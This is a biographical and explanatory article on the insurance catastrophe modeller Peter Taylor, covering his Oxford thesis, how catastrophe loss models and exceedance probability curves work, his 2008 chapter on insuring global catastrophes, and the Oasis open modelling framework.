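# Peter Taylor: insurance catastrophe modeller and Oxford research associate

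## From quantum theory to the insurance market and the Future of Humanity Institute (to 2008)

Peter Taylor, who died in November 2015, made his career as an insurance catastrophe modeller in London, estimating the cost of disasters. He later became a research associate of the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford group that studied large risks to humanity. He wrote the chapter on insurance in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a collection of essays on dangers that could seriously harm people worldwide. Readers from outside insurance are most likely to come across his name there.

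### A chemist's thesis

Most of what is on record about his career comes from two short biographies from 2008, one in the back of that book and one in the speakers' notes for the Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks Conference*. They differ on his doctorate. The book lists a BA in Chemistry and a DPhil (Oxford's name for a PhD) in "Physical Science". The conference notes list a DPhil on the foundations of quantum theory and don't mention chemistry.

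Taylor's thesis, *The Relation Between Classical and Quantum Mechanics* (1984), clears this up. He began with a chemist's puzzle. Chemists picture molecules as balls joined by flexible sticks, and the picture works, even though quantum theory, the accepted account of matter at that scale, contradicts many of the assumptions behind it. Taylor asked how chemists can have so few qualms about this. A chemistry graduate who spent his doctorate on that question could fairly use either label.

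His answer relied on what he called a domain of applicability. Two theories that start from different concepts can still agree over a limited range of circumstances, to within a proven approximation. He concluded that classical mechanics reduces to quantum mechanics in this restricted sense, and he set out a procedure for checking it. He also examined a 1974 proposal by the mathematical physicist Klaus Hepp, which uses a family of quantum theories with ever smaller values of Planck's constant (the number that sets the scale of quantum effects). Taylor argued that a limit of this sort, though widely accepted, does not prove the reduction. His 2008 chapter is also concerned throughout with where a model holds and where it stops holding, though neither he nor Simon Saunders, the Oxford philosopher who wrote a foreword to the thesis in 2018, connects the two works.

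Taylor submitted the thesis from Magdalen College in early 1984, with Brian Davies as his main supervisor. According to Saunders, he had left academia for the London insurance markets in 1981 and later took enough time off to finish it. He published none of it in journals. Saunders thought several sections deserved publication in their own right, and writes that the thesis had lain "unread and unknown" in the Bodleian Library. Saunders gives Taylor's age at death as 61, so he was born in late 1953 or in 1954 and was about 27 when he went into insurance.

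Peter Taylor is a common name, but Saunders's foreword and the conference biography both attribute the careers in quantum theory and insurance to the same man. The name Ian Nicol also links the two careers, though this is weaker evidence. Taylor thanked an Ian Nicol in the thesis and, in 2008, for catching errors in the insurance chapter. Someone of that name also helped edit the thesis for its 2018 release.

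### Twenty-five years in the City

According to the biography in Bostrom and Cirkovic, Taylor worked in the City of London, London's financial district, for twenty-five years. He began in management consultancy and later became a director of insurance brokers, underwriting businesses and market bodies. Brokers find insurers for their clients' risks, and underwriters decide which risks to accept and at what price. Taylor ran departments for IT, analysis and loss modelling, which estimates what a disaster would cost an insurer.

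The conference notes place all twenty-five years in the Lloyd's market and leave the consultancy out of that period. Lloyd's is a London insurance market where many separate underwriting groups, called syndicates, take on risks. The book's version is more detailed and probably more reliable. Neither biography names an employer or dates a post. If the twenty-five years began in 1981, they would have ended around 2006. Counting from his doctorate in 1984 would put the end after the book's publication. He did not retire then, since the conference notes describe him as still an active consultant in the City.

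### Pricing a disaster that has hardly ever happened

An insurer takes on another party's financial risk in return for a payment, the premium. In a simple example from Taylor's chapter, an insurer charges 0.1% of a house's £500,000 rebuilding cost and 0.5% of its £100,000 contents, a total of £1,000 a year. A rate of 0.1% amounts to expecting one total loss in a thousand years. Nobody has a thousand years of records for one house, but an insurer with 100,000 similar houses can expect about a hundred such losses every year. House fires are mostly independent of one another, so the total changes little from year to year, and last year's claims are a good guide to next year's.

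This arithmetic fails for earthquakes and hurricanes, which hit thousands of policies at once, so selling more policies in the same district makes a bad year worse. Insurers respond partly by buying reinsurance, which is insurance that covers part of their own losses. The reinsurer must also set a price, but there are too few past claims to base it on. If an event has a 1% chance of happening in any year, the chance that fifty years pass without one is 0.99^50, or about 60%, so an insurer with fifty years of perfect records would more likely than not have no example to work from.

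Old claims also go out of date, because people keep putting up more and costlier buildings in exposed places. Lloyd's (2008) put the loss in its standard Florida windstorm scenario at $70 billion for 2005 and $119 billion for 2008, citing new hurricane science and economic and demographic trends. Taylor writes that for much of the twentieth century, insurers largely guessed at such figures from their market share of the worst past losses.

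Catastrophe models replaced much of the guessing. These computer models simulate many possible disasters and estimate the insured loss from each. Taylor describes the usual design in five parts, following a 2006 report by a working party of UK actuaries. For example, suppose an insurer covers a $1 million hotel on a hurricane coast (the figures are invented).

1. The event module is a catalogue of simulated storms, each with a location, physical characteristics and a yearly chance of occurring, say 1 in 500.
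2. The hazard module converts a storm into conditions at the hotel's address. For a hurricane that means the wind at ground level, for an earthquake the shaking.
3. The exposure module is the list of what the insurer covers. It includes the hotel's location, age, use and construction.
4. The vulnerability module converts the wind and the type of building into a percentage of damage. If that is 30%, the damage comes to $300,000.
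5. The financial module applies the policy terms. If the owner bears the first $50,000, the insured loss is $250,000.

The model repeats this for every building on the insurer's books, adds up the losses from that storm, and moves on to the next storm. The insurer supplies the list of buildings and the policy terms. The other three parts are based on meteorology, seismology and engineering. Underwriters typically got them from specialist firms such as Risk Management Solutions (RMS), Applied Insurance Research (AIR) and EQECAT. Oasis, an open framework for such models, came later.

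What comes out is a long list of losses, each with a yearly chance attached. Sorted from the largest loss downwards, the list becomes an exceedance probability curve, a graph of the chance that losses in a year will exceed each given amount. Here is a toy version with four storms, again with invented numbers:

| Loss to the insurer | Yearly chance of this storm | Yearly chance of a loss this big or bigger |
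|---|---|---|
| $90 million | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| $45 million | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| $20 million | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| $6 million | 2.0% | 3.0% |

The last column is a running total of the middle one. (The total is slightly off because two of the storms could strike in one year, but at these odds the error hardly matters.) A real catalogue has far more storms, which fill in the gaps between the points.

The $20 million row matches the point Taylor marks on the curve in his chapter. In any one year the insurer has a 1% chance of losing $20 million or more. Insurers also call this the 1-in-100-year loss, a phrase that misleads people. Such losses can come less than a century apart, and the chance of at least one in thirty years is about 26%. The $20 million is the minimum size of such a loss, not the amount to expect in a bad year, and the toy insurer could lose $90 million.

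Multiplying each loss in the table by its chance and adding the results gives an expected loss of only $465,000 a year. That figure is the natural starting point for a premium, but an insurer that held only that much would fail the first time any of the four storms struck. Taylor notes that the UK regulator at the time required insurers to hold enough capital for a loss with a 1-in-200 yearly chance. On the toy curve, that loss is between $20 million and $45 million.

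The curve comes in two versions, an occurrence curve for the worst single event of the year and an aggregate curve for the year's total losses. The difference matters in a year like 2004, when several hurricanes hit Florida. The modelling firms also built their curves differently. RMS treated events as independent of each other. AIR simulated long runs of years, so if 100 years out of 10,000 had losses of $20 million or more, the 1% point was $20 million. Taylor thought AIR's method was more general and conceptually the simplest, since it lets one event in a year depend on another.

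### The Lighthill Risk Network

Models like these depend on outside science, and Taylor's next project was meant to help insurers access it. The Lighthill Risk Network dates from 2006, according to his biography in the book, and opened the following spring. Wilson and Taylor (2007), respectively the network's research coordinator and project director, announced the launch in a trade article. For an introductory £5,000 a year, a subscriber would get seminars, data sets, expert panels and, from July, help finding a specialist to talk to. Using climate change as an example, they asked how an insurer could know whether the scientists were talking sense, or what a warmer climate would mean for one region's weather in the short term. The network had a panel on the subject in partnership with the Met Office, the UK's weather service. Wilson and Taylor also said that experts should not have to give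 their time for free, and that subscriptions would go towards extending the research network and getting specialists to take part.

The founder members were Lloyd's, the insurer Catlin, the reinsurance brokers Benfield and Guy Carpenter, and RMS. A government department and two research councils funded the website. The chairman was Dougal Goodman, who had been responsible for an earlier initiative, TSUNAMI, in the late 1990s. By 2008 Taylor was his deputy.

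It is less clear how far the network was Taylor's own creation. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, writes that Taylor started it in conjunction with the institute's programme on global catastrophic risk. Taylor's own conference biography says only that he "helped to establish" it, and the launch article lists the people in charge without mentioning the institute. The biography's more modest account is probably right, given how many firms and public bodies were involved.

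After the floods of summer 2007, a contact made through the network led Lloyd's to a map of the flooded area, drawn with airborne laser measurements, which insurers could use to check claims. The network outlasted its planned first three years, and Goodman (2011), in *Resilience in Insurance*, still described it as a consortium of insurers and brokers that built links with researchers.

### Oxford again

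The Future of Humanity Institute opened in 2005 with money from Oxford's James Martin 21st Century School. The philosopher Nick Bostrom directed it, and by Sandberg's count it had only three other salaried researchers in its early years. No source dates Taylor's arrival, but he had probably joined by the middle of 2007, because Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* lists the Lighthill network among the institute's projects of 2005 to 2007, citing the institute's own report for that period. He kept up his City consultancy and spent as much time as he could at the institute.

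In July 2007 he returned to the subject of his doctorate. According to his conference biography, he organised Everett@50, a meeting in Oxford for the fiftieth anniversary of Hugh Everett's "many worlds" interpretation of quantum mechanics. In this interpretation, every possible outcome of a measurement happens, each in its own branch of the universe. Byrne (2007), in *Many worlds in Oxford*, reported three days of heated argument among thirty-odd philosophers and physicists, and named Saunders and David Wallace, both of Oxford, as the organisers. Taylor does not appear in that report, nor among the speakers listed in the *Transcript round-table discussion* (2007) of the closing session on 21 July. He may have handled the practical side while the philosophers set the programme, but that is a guess.

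Much of the argument was about what it means to give one outcome of a measurement a 99% probability and another 1% if both happen. Wallace and his allies used rules for rational choice to argue that a rational person should be indifferent between two equally weighted outcomes, and that the usual quantum probabilities then follow as a theorem. David Albert of Columbia University objected that this could at best explain how people bet, not the physical evidence. Taylor knew the problem from his thesis, which had built a general theory of mechanics on states with an intrinsic probability structure.

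In 2008 he organised a seminar series on risk for the James Martin School, according to the conference biography, which gives no speakers or topics. *Global Catastrophic Risks* came out the same year. The idea for the book dated from 2004, before the institute existed, when Milan Ćirković, a Belgrade astronomer and Bostrom's co-editor, was visiting Oxford. In their acknowledgements Bostrom and Ćirković thank Taylor and Rafaela Hillerbrand, a research fellow at the institute, for "scientific assistance", which suggests that Taylor worked on more of the book than his own chapter. He cites reports published in 2007, so he cannot have finished that chapter before then. The sources do not record who asked him to write it, or why.

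## The 2008 chapter on catastrophes and insurance

In his twenty-page chapter in the 2008 book, "Catastrophes and insurance", Taylor asks how far the methods that insurers developed for hurricanes and earthquakes can be extended. He expects them to fall short for newer global dangers such as threats from biotechnology. He also presented the argument in a talk, *Insurance and Catastrophes*, at the Future of Humanity Institute's conference in Oxford on 18 July 2008, the day after the book's launch. His abstract for the talk is nearly the same as the chapter's opening paragraph.

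In both he writes that computer models have "tamed" the problem of estimating many extreme risks. Later in the chapter he more cautiously credits the industry with understanding many natural perils "to within an order of magnitude". By that standard, a modelled loss of $20 million could turn out to be $2 million or $200 million.

### Three kinds of catastrophe

Taylor groups catastrophes by how they produce claims. Physical catastrophes, such as earthquakes and windstorms, destroy property. Liability catastrophes make policyholders legally responsible for harm to others. One of his examples is asbestos, which was considered a wonder material for years before studies in the 1970s drew serious attention to its effects on health. Systemic catastrophes start with the failure of something many businesses depend on, such as a stock market or a computer network. The groups overlap (war appears in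 all three), but the grouping matters because the loss models he describes deal with physical damage.

One kind of catastrophe can also set off another. When share prices collapsed in 2000, investors sued banks and company directors, which led to large claims on liability insurers. Taylor writes that linear regression, the usual way of measuring how risks move together, can fail in such extreme cases. If two lines of business each have a 1% chance of a disastrous year and are independent, both disasters fall in the same year about once in 10,000 years. If one disaster always brings on the other, both happen once in 100 years. Records of ordinary years are little help in choosing between those figures. Taylor recommends copulas, mathematical functions that join separate probability distributions into one and can make the link stronger in the extremes than in normal times.

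Insurers also use the word "catastrophe" for events far smaller than the ones in the book. Taylor cites a US industry service that sets the threshold at $5 million. Baum (2009), in *Review of: Global Catastrophic Risks*, gives the editors' threshold as roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, two million times the insurance figure.

Business leaders were not thinking on that scale either. Taylor reviewed the World Economic Forum's 2006 report on global risks, which drew on the opinions of executives, economists and academics. They rated a Japanese earthquake and a pandemic as severe threats, but not climate change or any technological risk. Taylor thinks this is because global catastrophic risks are "too big and too remote to be treated seriously".

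### Chance, loss and uncertainty

An exceedance probability curve covers two dimensions of a risk, the size of a loss and its probability. Taylor adds a third, uncertainty about the curve itself. He takes the idea from a 1981 paper by Kaplan and Garrick on measuring risk, and from Ted Yellman of Boeing, who wrote in 2000 about uncertainty over the accuracy of the "mental models" people use to predict losses.

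A player with fair dice knows the odds exactly and can still lose. Insurers call this process risk. They also face model risk, since the model may have the wrong storms in its catalogue or misrepresent how roofs fail. Simulating more years smooths the model's curve but can't reveal these errors.

Taylor's terminology is slightly inconsistent here. In one passage he seems to use "process risk" to mean the choice of settings within a model, and he suggests dealing with it by varying the model's assumptions, which tests the settings but doesn't address chance. This doesn't affect his main point that, for emerging risks, the settings and the choice of model matter most, because there is little or no evidence for preferring one over another.

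The third dimension affects the price. An underwriter starts with the expected claims and adds commissions, running expenses, the cost of holding capital and a profit margin. Taylor also lists a subjective charge for uncertainty, which he says can be the largest part of the premium in some lines, such as cover against a government confiscating an asset.

Reinsurance underwriters have a saying that "nothing is less than one on line". The rate on line is the yearly premium divided by the most the reinsurer could have to pay, so the saying means that this rate should be at least 1%, whatever the model's output. Suppose a reinsurer agrees to pay up to $10 million of an insurer's hurricane losses, and the model gives a 1-in-500 chance of losing the full $10 million and no chance of a smaller claim. Expected claims are $20,000 a year, but the reinsurer asks for at least $100,000. If a revised model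 cut the chance to 1 in 2,000, expected claims would fall to $5,000 a year, but the minimum premium would still be $100,000.

So nobody can infer the probability of an extreme event from the price of insuring it. Taken at face value, the $100,000 price would imply a 1-in-100 chance, five times the modelled figure. Taylor thinks prices are a better guide for more frequent losses, and better still for contracts such as weather futures, which depend on a measured quantity.

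Suppose the underwriter is 90% sure that the 1-in-500 figure is right. For the overall chance to reach the 1% floor, the underwriter would have to believe that the true odds are about 1 in 12 if the model is wrong, which is a lot of doubt about a peril as well studied as hurricanes. The floor probably also covers capital and expenses, though Taylor explains it only by "the vagaries of life".

### Weighting several models

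That last sum is an average over two possible models. Taylor proposes that insurers do this openly by running several models, weighting each by how much they trust it, and combining the curves. He gives no figures, so the ones below are invented.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | |
| Chance of losing $20 million or more | 1% | 2% | 0.5% | 1.2% |
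| Chance of losing $200 million or more | 0.01% | 0.5% | 0.001% | 0.155% |

For the $20 million loss, the sum is 0.5 × 1% + 0.3 × 2% + 0.2 × 0.5% = 1.2%. Repeating this calculation for every size of loss produces a new curve.

Taylor calls the result a "convolution" of the models, in quotation marks, but the standard name for a weighted average of distributions is a mixture. A convolution is the distribution of a sum, such as the total loss from two independent storms. Taking the word literally would mean adding the three models' losses together, which would count the same hurricane three times.

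The method behaves differently at the far end of the curve, where Model B supplies about 97% of the combined figure for the $200 million loss, although it has less than a third of the weight. An estimate of extreme risk therefore depends largely on how much weight the most pessimistic model deserves, and Taylor doesn't say how to decide that. Modellers can at least check hurricane models against past storms, but for an engineered pandemic they would have to ask experts. Established methods for doing so include formal expert elicitation and Delphi surveys, and Baum thought their absence was the most glaring gap in the book's coverage of methods.

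Taylor expected some resistance to making the models' uncertainty explicit. Modellers might not want to give up the certainty of a single curve, underwriters might find the doubt uncomfortable, and regulators might worry that it would give insurers more latitude. But he thought the change would bring the models closer to how experienced underwriters already judge risks.

### Tools for risks without a record

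Averaging helps only if at least one of the models includes the thing that goes wrong. Taylor raises this problem himself, asking whether for many risks "we are unable to produce a probability distribution" even after allowing for errors in the model and its settings. He points out that nobody in the insurance industry had foreseen the concerted attacks of 11 September 2001 on the World Trade Center and the Pentagon, despite years of experience with terrorism.

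The simplest tool Taylor offers is qualitative assessment, in which people rank risks as low, medium or high for likelihood and harm. He hopes to connect these rankings to the numbers in loss models. But the World Economic Forum's 2006 ratings, which left out technology, also rested on subjective judgement, as he notes.

His other two tools, complexity science and extreme value statistics, both rely on a regularity in the sizes of events. He cites a 1998 study of wildfires in different parts of the world. When the researchers plotted the frequency of fires against their size on logarithmic scales, the points fell on a descending straight line, which represents a power law, and the slopes were similar from place to place. Taylor says the same pattern appears in extreme tides, rainfall, wind and large insurance losses.

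A power law lets analysts estimate the chance of events bigger than any on record. Each tenfold increase in size makes events rarer by a fixed factor. Suppose losses of $1 billion or more have a 1% yearly chance. If the factor is 10, losses of $1 trillion or more have a chance of 1 in 100,000. If it is 30, the chance is 1 in 2.7 million. Analysts have to fit the slope, which sets this factor, mostly to small events, and a moderate error in it becomes a huge error in the estimated chance of the largest ones.

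Taylor reports that the Dutch applied this kind of extrapolation to tide levels recorded since 1880 to set their dikes at a height the sea should exceed only once in 10,000 years. Before Hurricane Katrina, most of the dikes in New Orleans met a 1-in-30-year standard, which implies about a 64% chance of a higher flood within thirty years.

Tides are a favourable case, though, because the record is long and the physics of a large surge is much like that of a small one. Biotechnology has no comparable series of small disasters from which to work out the large ones. Taylor also passes on the wildfire study's warning that forest managers in southern California appear to have made large fires more severe by putting out small ones. People can therefore change the pattern that the forecast depends on.

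### Where insurance stops

Even for familiar disasters, insurance covers only part of the damage. Taylor quotes estimates by the reinsurer Swiss Re that catastrophes cost $230 billion in 2005, of which insurers covered $83 billion. The Pakistan earthquake that year was hugely destructive, but property there was worth so little that the losses came to only about $5 billion, most of them uninsured. Some risks, such as houses on a flood plain, are uneconomic to insure. Others, such as terrorism, are too uncertain, and governments may step in to cover them, as the United States did after 2001.

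Taylor gives three conditions for insurance and business to work well:

- Insurers have evidence about past losses and legal precedent for what a policy covers.
- The capital available matches the capital at risk.
- The return reflects the chance of losing that capital.

He writes that global catastrophic risks fail all of them, without going through them one by one. They clearly fail the first, because the worst events have no record of claims and no court has ruled on them. They fail the second by a wide margin on later figures. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, puts the combined surplus of US property and casualty insurers, roughly the capital they have to absorb losses, at about $1.1 trillion, and a catastrophe at the book's threshold would cost about nine times that. As for the return, the underwriters' 1% minimum would mean a premium of $100 billion a year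 for $10 trillion of cover, which the insurers couldn't pay out in full.

### Insurers and regulators

Taylor is more hopeful about how quickly insurers adapt. Early in the chapter he suggests that their responsiveness to rapidly changing risks "may well prove more effective than regulation, international cooperation, or legislation", but he offers no comparison to back this up. This suggestion follows a list of new dangers that includes "the largely unrecognized risks of nanotechnology and machine intelligence". He mentions machine intelligence only once more, in a list of risks "beyond the radar of the business world" that he expected over the next five to twenty years (2013 to 2028, counting from publication). He doesn't say what danger machine intelligence poses, and his table of catastrophes omits it.

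Insurers' response to AI in 2025 and 2026 partly tests Taylor's suggestion. Most business policies had neither mentioned AI nor excluded it, so insurers were carrying the risk without having priced it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was of this kind as of March 2026. Many insurers responded by limiting their cover. W. R. Berkley filed a broad exclusion in late 2025, and *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) reports that the organisation that drafts standard US liability forms introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A lawyer quoted in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) said it was too early to know how insurers would use them. Other insurers moved towards explicit cover. Insurance Journal's *Markets/Coverages* (2026) reported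 in September that Beazley and CFC had confirmed AI-related cover in cyber policies, though Beazley was spelling out protection its customers already had. Specialist policies now pay up to $50 million, which Trout and colleagues consider at least ten times too little for the largest deployments. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that nobody publicly offers cover for the failure of one widely used model causing losses across many insurers at once, which is the case closest to Taylor's subject. Insurers did react fast, but largely by changing the limits of what they cover, and US exclusions still needed regulators' approval. Trout, who works for an AI insurer, thinks insurers could make AI developers more careful about catastrophic risks, but only with a legal mandate, which would combine legislation and insurance.

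### "We should have a go"

Taylor ends optimistically. He writes that loss modelling, a deeper understanding of uncertainty and the new techniques "give good reason to suppose we can deal with these risks", as people have dealt with others in the past. He adds that the history of insurance indicates that "we should have a go".

Baum, then a geographer at Pennsylvania State University, gave the chapter one sentence in his review. He took Taylor to be arguing that insurers cannot cover global catastrophes but can offer helpful methods and experience in assessing risk, and added in brackets, "who would collect the benefits?!?" The joke applies to human extinction, but at the book's threshold of 10 million deaths, more than 99% of the world's population would still be alive, and the difficulty would be finding a solvent insurer to pay them. Taylor's own reasons, which concern evidence and capital,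 fit that case better.

Baum's reading is fair, and it is also the most defensible version of Taylor's optimism. Trying to estimate the chances of a global catastrophe takes little effort and may expose a bad assumption. The claim that people can deal with these risks as they dealt with earlier ones is much harder to defend. Taylor had just asked whether some risks allow any probability distribution, and none of his tools can be used to settle that question. Complexity science and extreme value statistics require a record of similar events, while a qualitative ranking doesn't require one but doesn't produce a distribution either. In his opening paragraph he names biotechnology as an example of the risks he has in mind, but he never applies the techniques to it.

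The history he appeals to is also mixed. Insurers learned about hurricanes by repeatedly paying claims for them and staying in business. He writes that after 11 September 2001, one more major earthquake or windstorm would have brought down many reinsurers and threatened the whole industry. The next years happened to be mild enough for the industry to rebuild its reserves.

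## Open catastrophe models and later work at Oxford (from 2012)

By 2012, Taylor was involved with Oasis, a not-for-profit platform that can run catastrophe models from different makers. News reports of its launch in 2014 quote a Peter Taylor as technical director without mentioning Oxford. *Five Challenges in Outcome Space*, a talk Taylor gave in November 2012 at the annual meeting of the Casualty Actuarial Society, an American professional body, links him to both Oxford and Oasis. Its last slide has two email addresses, one at Oasis and one at Oxford's philosophy faculty, which housed the Future of Humanity Institute.

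Other details fit. Earlier that month, Airmic's *Modelling* (2012) described a Peter Taylor who spoke at an insurance seminar as a former reinsurance underwriter and Oxford research fellow. Dickie Whitaker, who ran Oasis, also co-founded the Lighthill Risk Network, according to his biography in Swiss Re's *Dickie Whitaker Chief Executive Oasis LMF*. (That is one more reason to doubt that the network was mainly Taylor's creation.)

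### How wrong the curve could be

In 2008 Taylor had argued that an exceedance probability curve needs a third dimension, uncertainty about the curve itself. In the 2012 talk he showed how large that uncertainty could be. The curve is least reliable for the rare, large losses most likely to ruin an insurer. In one example, estimates of the 1-in-10-year loss range from about $160 million to $178 million, while estimates of the 1-in-1,000-year loss range from about $240 million to $388 million.

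This matters for how much capital an insurer holds. Suppose two insurers both estimate their 1-in-200-year loss at $100 million, but one estimate could be off by $5 million and the other by $50 million. A regulator who looks only at the central figure will ask both for the same amount. Taylor suggested reporting a range and expressing the uncertainty as an amount of contingent capital, money an insurer could call on if it needed more.

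He also returned to his 2008 proposal to weight several models. This time he suggested setting the weights by subjective judgement and updating them by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. If an insurer gives model A a weight of 80% and model B 20%, and then a hurricane season occurs that is four times as likely under B as under A, the weights become equal. But evidence about rare events accumulates slowly. If two equally weighted models put the yearly chance of some large loss at 1% and 2%, ten years without one moves the weights only to about 53% and 47%. So for extreme losses the weights will mostly reflect the initial judgement.

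Every model omits some dangers. Taylor sorted these into Donald Rumsfeld's categories and suggested an allowance for each. Known unknowns included faults like the one that caused the Christchurch earthquake. Unknown knowns were dangers that people understood but the model left out, such as tsunamis. For unknown unknowns, he proposed an allowance based on the industry's past errors.

Lloyd's took notice of this side of his work. Its director of performance management, Tom Bolt, credited "Peter Taylor of Oxford University" with the best summary of the uncertainties in using models. The slide that Bolt (2014), in *Challenges communicating uncertainty of risk estimates*, attributed to him has three groups:

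- Model uncertainty includes an inadequate model, the wrong choice of model, wrong settings and calculation errors.
- Data uncertainty includes buildings recorded in the wrong place or at too low a value.
- Unmodelled uncertainty includes policy wordings, the cost of handling claims and contingent business interruption, which is income a firm loses because a disaster hit its supplier.

The list separates a model's settings from the choice of model more clearly than the 2008 chapter did.

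The two men seem to have interpreted the 2011 Japanese earthquake and tsunami differently. According to Airmic, Taylor told the seminar that the models did not capture events of that severity. Bolt said the loss was a 1-in-900-year event and that most people do not look beyond 1-in-500-year events, which puts more of the blame on the models' users. Both wanted underwriters to rely less on a single output. Bolt said Lloyd's was considering making firms tell their boards how uncertain their modelled figures were.

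### An open framework

In the early 2010s insurers had few suppliers of catastrophe models to choose from. Whitaker said in *Q&A with Dickie Whitaker* (Leader's Edge, 2014) that no new supplier had succeeded since 1994, because a closed system required too many skills in one place. A university group that understood floods, for example, would also have had to work out how water damages buildings and write software to apply insurance policies.

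Oasis supplies the calculation software and a standard way of connecting the other parts of a model to it. Flood specialists can then contribute only the flood part, which an insurer can combine with someone else's damage estimates. The founders also hoped to make modelling cheaper and to let users see how a model produced its results.

Oasis was announced at the 2011 Monte Carlo Rendezvous, a reinsurance industry gathering, according to Artemis' *Catastrophe loss modelling framework Oasis launches*. *Oasis Loss Modelling Framework (LMF)*, from Lloyd's, gives 2012 as the founding year. Climate-KIC, an EU climate innovation programme, contributed €2.8 million, according to its announcement *Major breakthrough in prediction of financial damage* (2014), and several of its partner institutes built models.

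Oasis launched on 29 January 2014, owned by 21 insurers, reinsurers and brokers, including Lloyd's. The trade magazine Carrier Management reported that membership cost £20,000 a year and gave direct access to the code and a place in the working parties. The first commercial models covered floods, earthquakes, a tsunami off the Pacific Northwest and Brazilian bush fires.

Taylor's launch statement was about uncertainty, while most of the others were about choice and cost. He said Oasis "reveals the uncertainties in pricing and capital adequacy" that come from variations in the model and the insurer's own data, and "from within the calculations themselves". He thought "quantitative insights into what we don't know" would lead to better decisions. He did not say that Oasis would make the estimates more accurate, and a shared calculation engine would not do that by itself.

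### From damage to claim

One uncertainty in the calculation is how badly a given storm damages a given house, because similar houses in the same street can fare very differently. Taylor illustrated this with figures from Hurricane Ike, which hit Texas in September 2008. Of 10,150 homes assessed in La Porte, 28.9% had no damage, 66.4% minor damage and 4.7% major damage, so an average would describe few of them well.

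Oasis LMF's *Modelling methodology* describes how the platform keeps the different outcomes apart. It divides the possible strengths of the wind at a house into bins, each with a probability. A vulnerability matrix then gives the chance of each level of damage for each wind strength. Here is an invented case with two wind bins and three levels of damage:

| Wind at the house | Chance | No damage | 10% damage | 50% damage |
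|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 60% | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Strong | 40% | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| Combined | | 46% | 38% | 16% |

The first combined figure is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 10% = 46%, and the others work the same way.

The software next draws random numbers between 0 and 1. In this example, a number below 0.46 means no damage, one between 0.46 and 0.84 means 10% damage, and anything higher means 50%. Real damage bins are mostly ranges, so the software also picks a point within the range. It then multiplies the damage by the insured value to get a loss, and applies the policy terms to each loss separately.

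To see why the order matters, suppose the house is worth £200,000 and the owner bears the first £20,000 of any damage, the deductible.

| Damage | Chance | Loss | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | £0 | £0 |
| 10% | 38% | £20,000 | £0 |
| 50% | 16% | £100,000 | £80,000 |
| Average | | £23,600 | £12,800 |

The insurer should expect to pay £12,800 if this storm strikes. A modeller who averaged the damage first and then subtracted the deductible would get £23,600 − £20,000 = £3,600, less than a third of the right answer. This shortcut subtracts £20,000 even when there is no damage, which happens 46% of the time, so its result is too low by 46% of £20,000, or £9,200.

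A cap on the payout causes the opposite error. If the policy had no deductible but paid at most £50,000, the average loss of £23,600 would be under the cap, so the shortcut would give that as the expected claim. The correct figure is 0.38 × £20,000 + 0.16 × £50,000 = £15,600. Reinsurance contracts usually have both a threshold and a cap, so the error can go either way and is hard to predict.

Random draws add noise, so the estimate of the £12,800 claim would typically be off by about £2,900 with 100 draws and about £290 with 10,000.

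In his 2012 talk Taylor had already warned against a subtler shortcut, replacing the real pattern of damage with a smooth textbook curve because it is convenient. He compared one such curve, the beta distribution, with an empirical pattern that had the same average loss of $48 million. For a reinsurance contract covering $100 million of losses above the first $25 million, the average payout was $26 million with the beta curve and $27 million with the empirical pattern. An underwriter who checked only these averages would have missed the larger difference in the 1-in-20-year payout, which was $77 million with the beta curve and $95 million with the empirical pattern.

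Oasis makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution and has separate bins for no damage and total damage. This is close to what Taylor was recommending in 2012, and as technical director he probably had a hand in the design, though the documentation does not credit it to anyone. The documentation also uses "convolving", in quotation marks, for the step that combines wind and damage. Taylor's 2008 chapter uses the word in the same loose sense, which is a small clue to his involvement, though the usage could simply be common in the trade.

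### "Open to misuse"

An established modelling firm warned at the launch that Oasis could be "open to misuse", according to *Insurers play down ‘misuse’ threat of open source cat model framework*. Insurers played down the threat and welcomed the launch.

The firm had a commercial reason to object, but the concern is reasonable. Oasis can apply a deductible correctly to losses based on a worthless flood map, and the output will look as precise as any other. With more models to choose from, an insurer could also more easily shop around for the one that gives the lowest loss, and so the lowest capital requirement.

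Closed models carry a similar risk, though, because users cannot inspect the assumptions and have to rely on the vendor's reputation. Openness helps if insurers employ people who can judge a model and regulators ask why a firm chose the one it did, but otherwise it mostly gives insurers more models to choose from.

### Taylor's last year at Oxford

OxTalks, the university's events site, lists a Peter Taylor as a Research Fellow of the Oxford Martin School, formerly the James Martin School. On 18 May 2015 he spoke at the European Studies Centre on "The insurance market: Ensuring performance, reputation and trust". The listing has no abstract, but the talk was probably part of a series on finance that term. His hosts, the economists David Vines and Adam Bennett, also chaired talks in that series, including one on rebuilding trust in banks, which Zeitz (2015) wrote up.

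The identification is based on his name, the subject and the institution, but is fairly safe. An undated Oxford Martin School seminar page, *Samuel Evans, Said Business School and Peter Taylor, Future of Humanity Institute*, lists him at the institute, which was part of the School. The new title does not necessarily mean that he had changed jobs, since the School also listed other institute researchers, such as Anders Sandberg, as its own fellows. The May talk, six months before his death, is the last dated record of his work.

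In the month he died, the Future of Humanity Institute and the insurer Amlin published a white paper on the danger of a whole industry relying on the same models, a subject close to his own. Oxford Martin School's *Landmark white paper published on systemic risk in insurance models* (2015) says 30 researchers and practitioners contributed to it. The contributor list has 30 names, including Sandberg and staff of RMS and AIR, but not Taylor's. The institute closed in April 2024.

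### When everyone uses the same model

An insurer whose model misses a flood zone charges too little there and may fail when the flood comes. If every insurer uses the same model, they all undercharge there and get into financial trouble in the same week. Their reinsurers, which may also use the model, then face all the claims at once.

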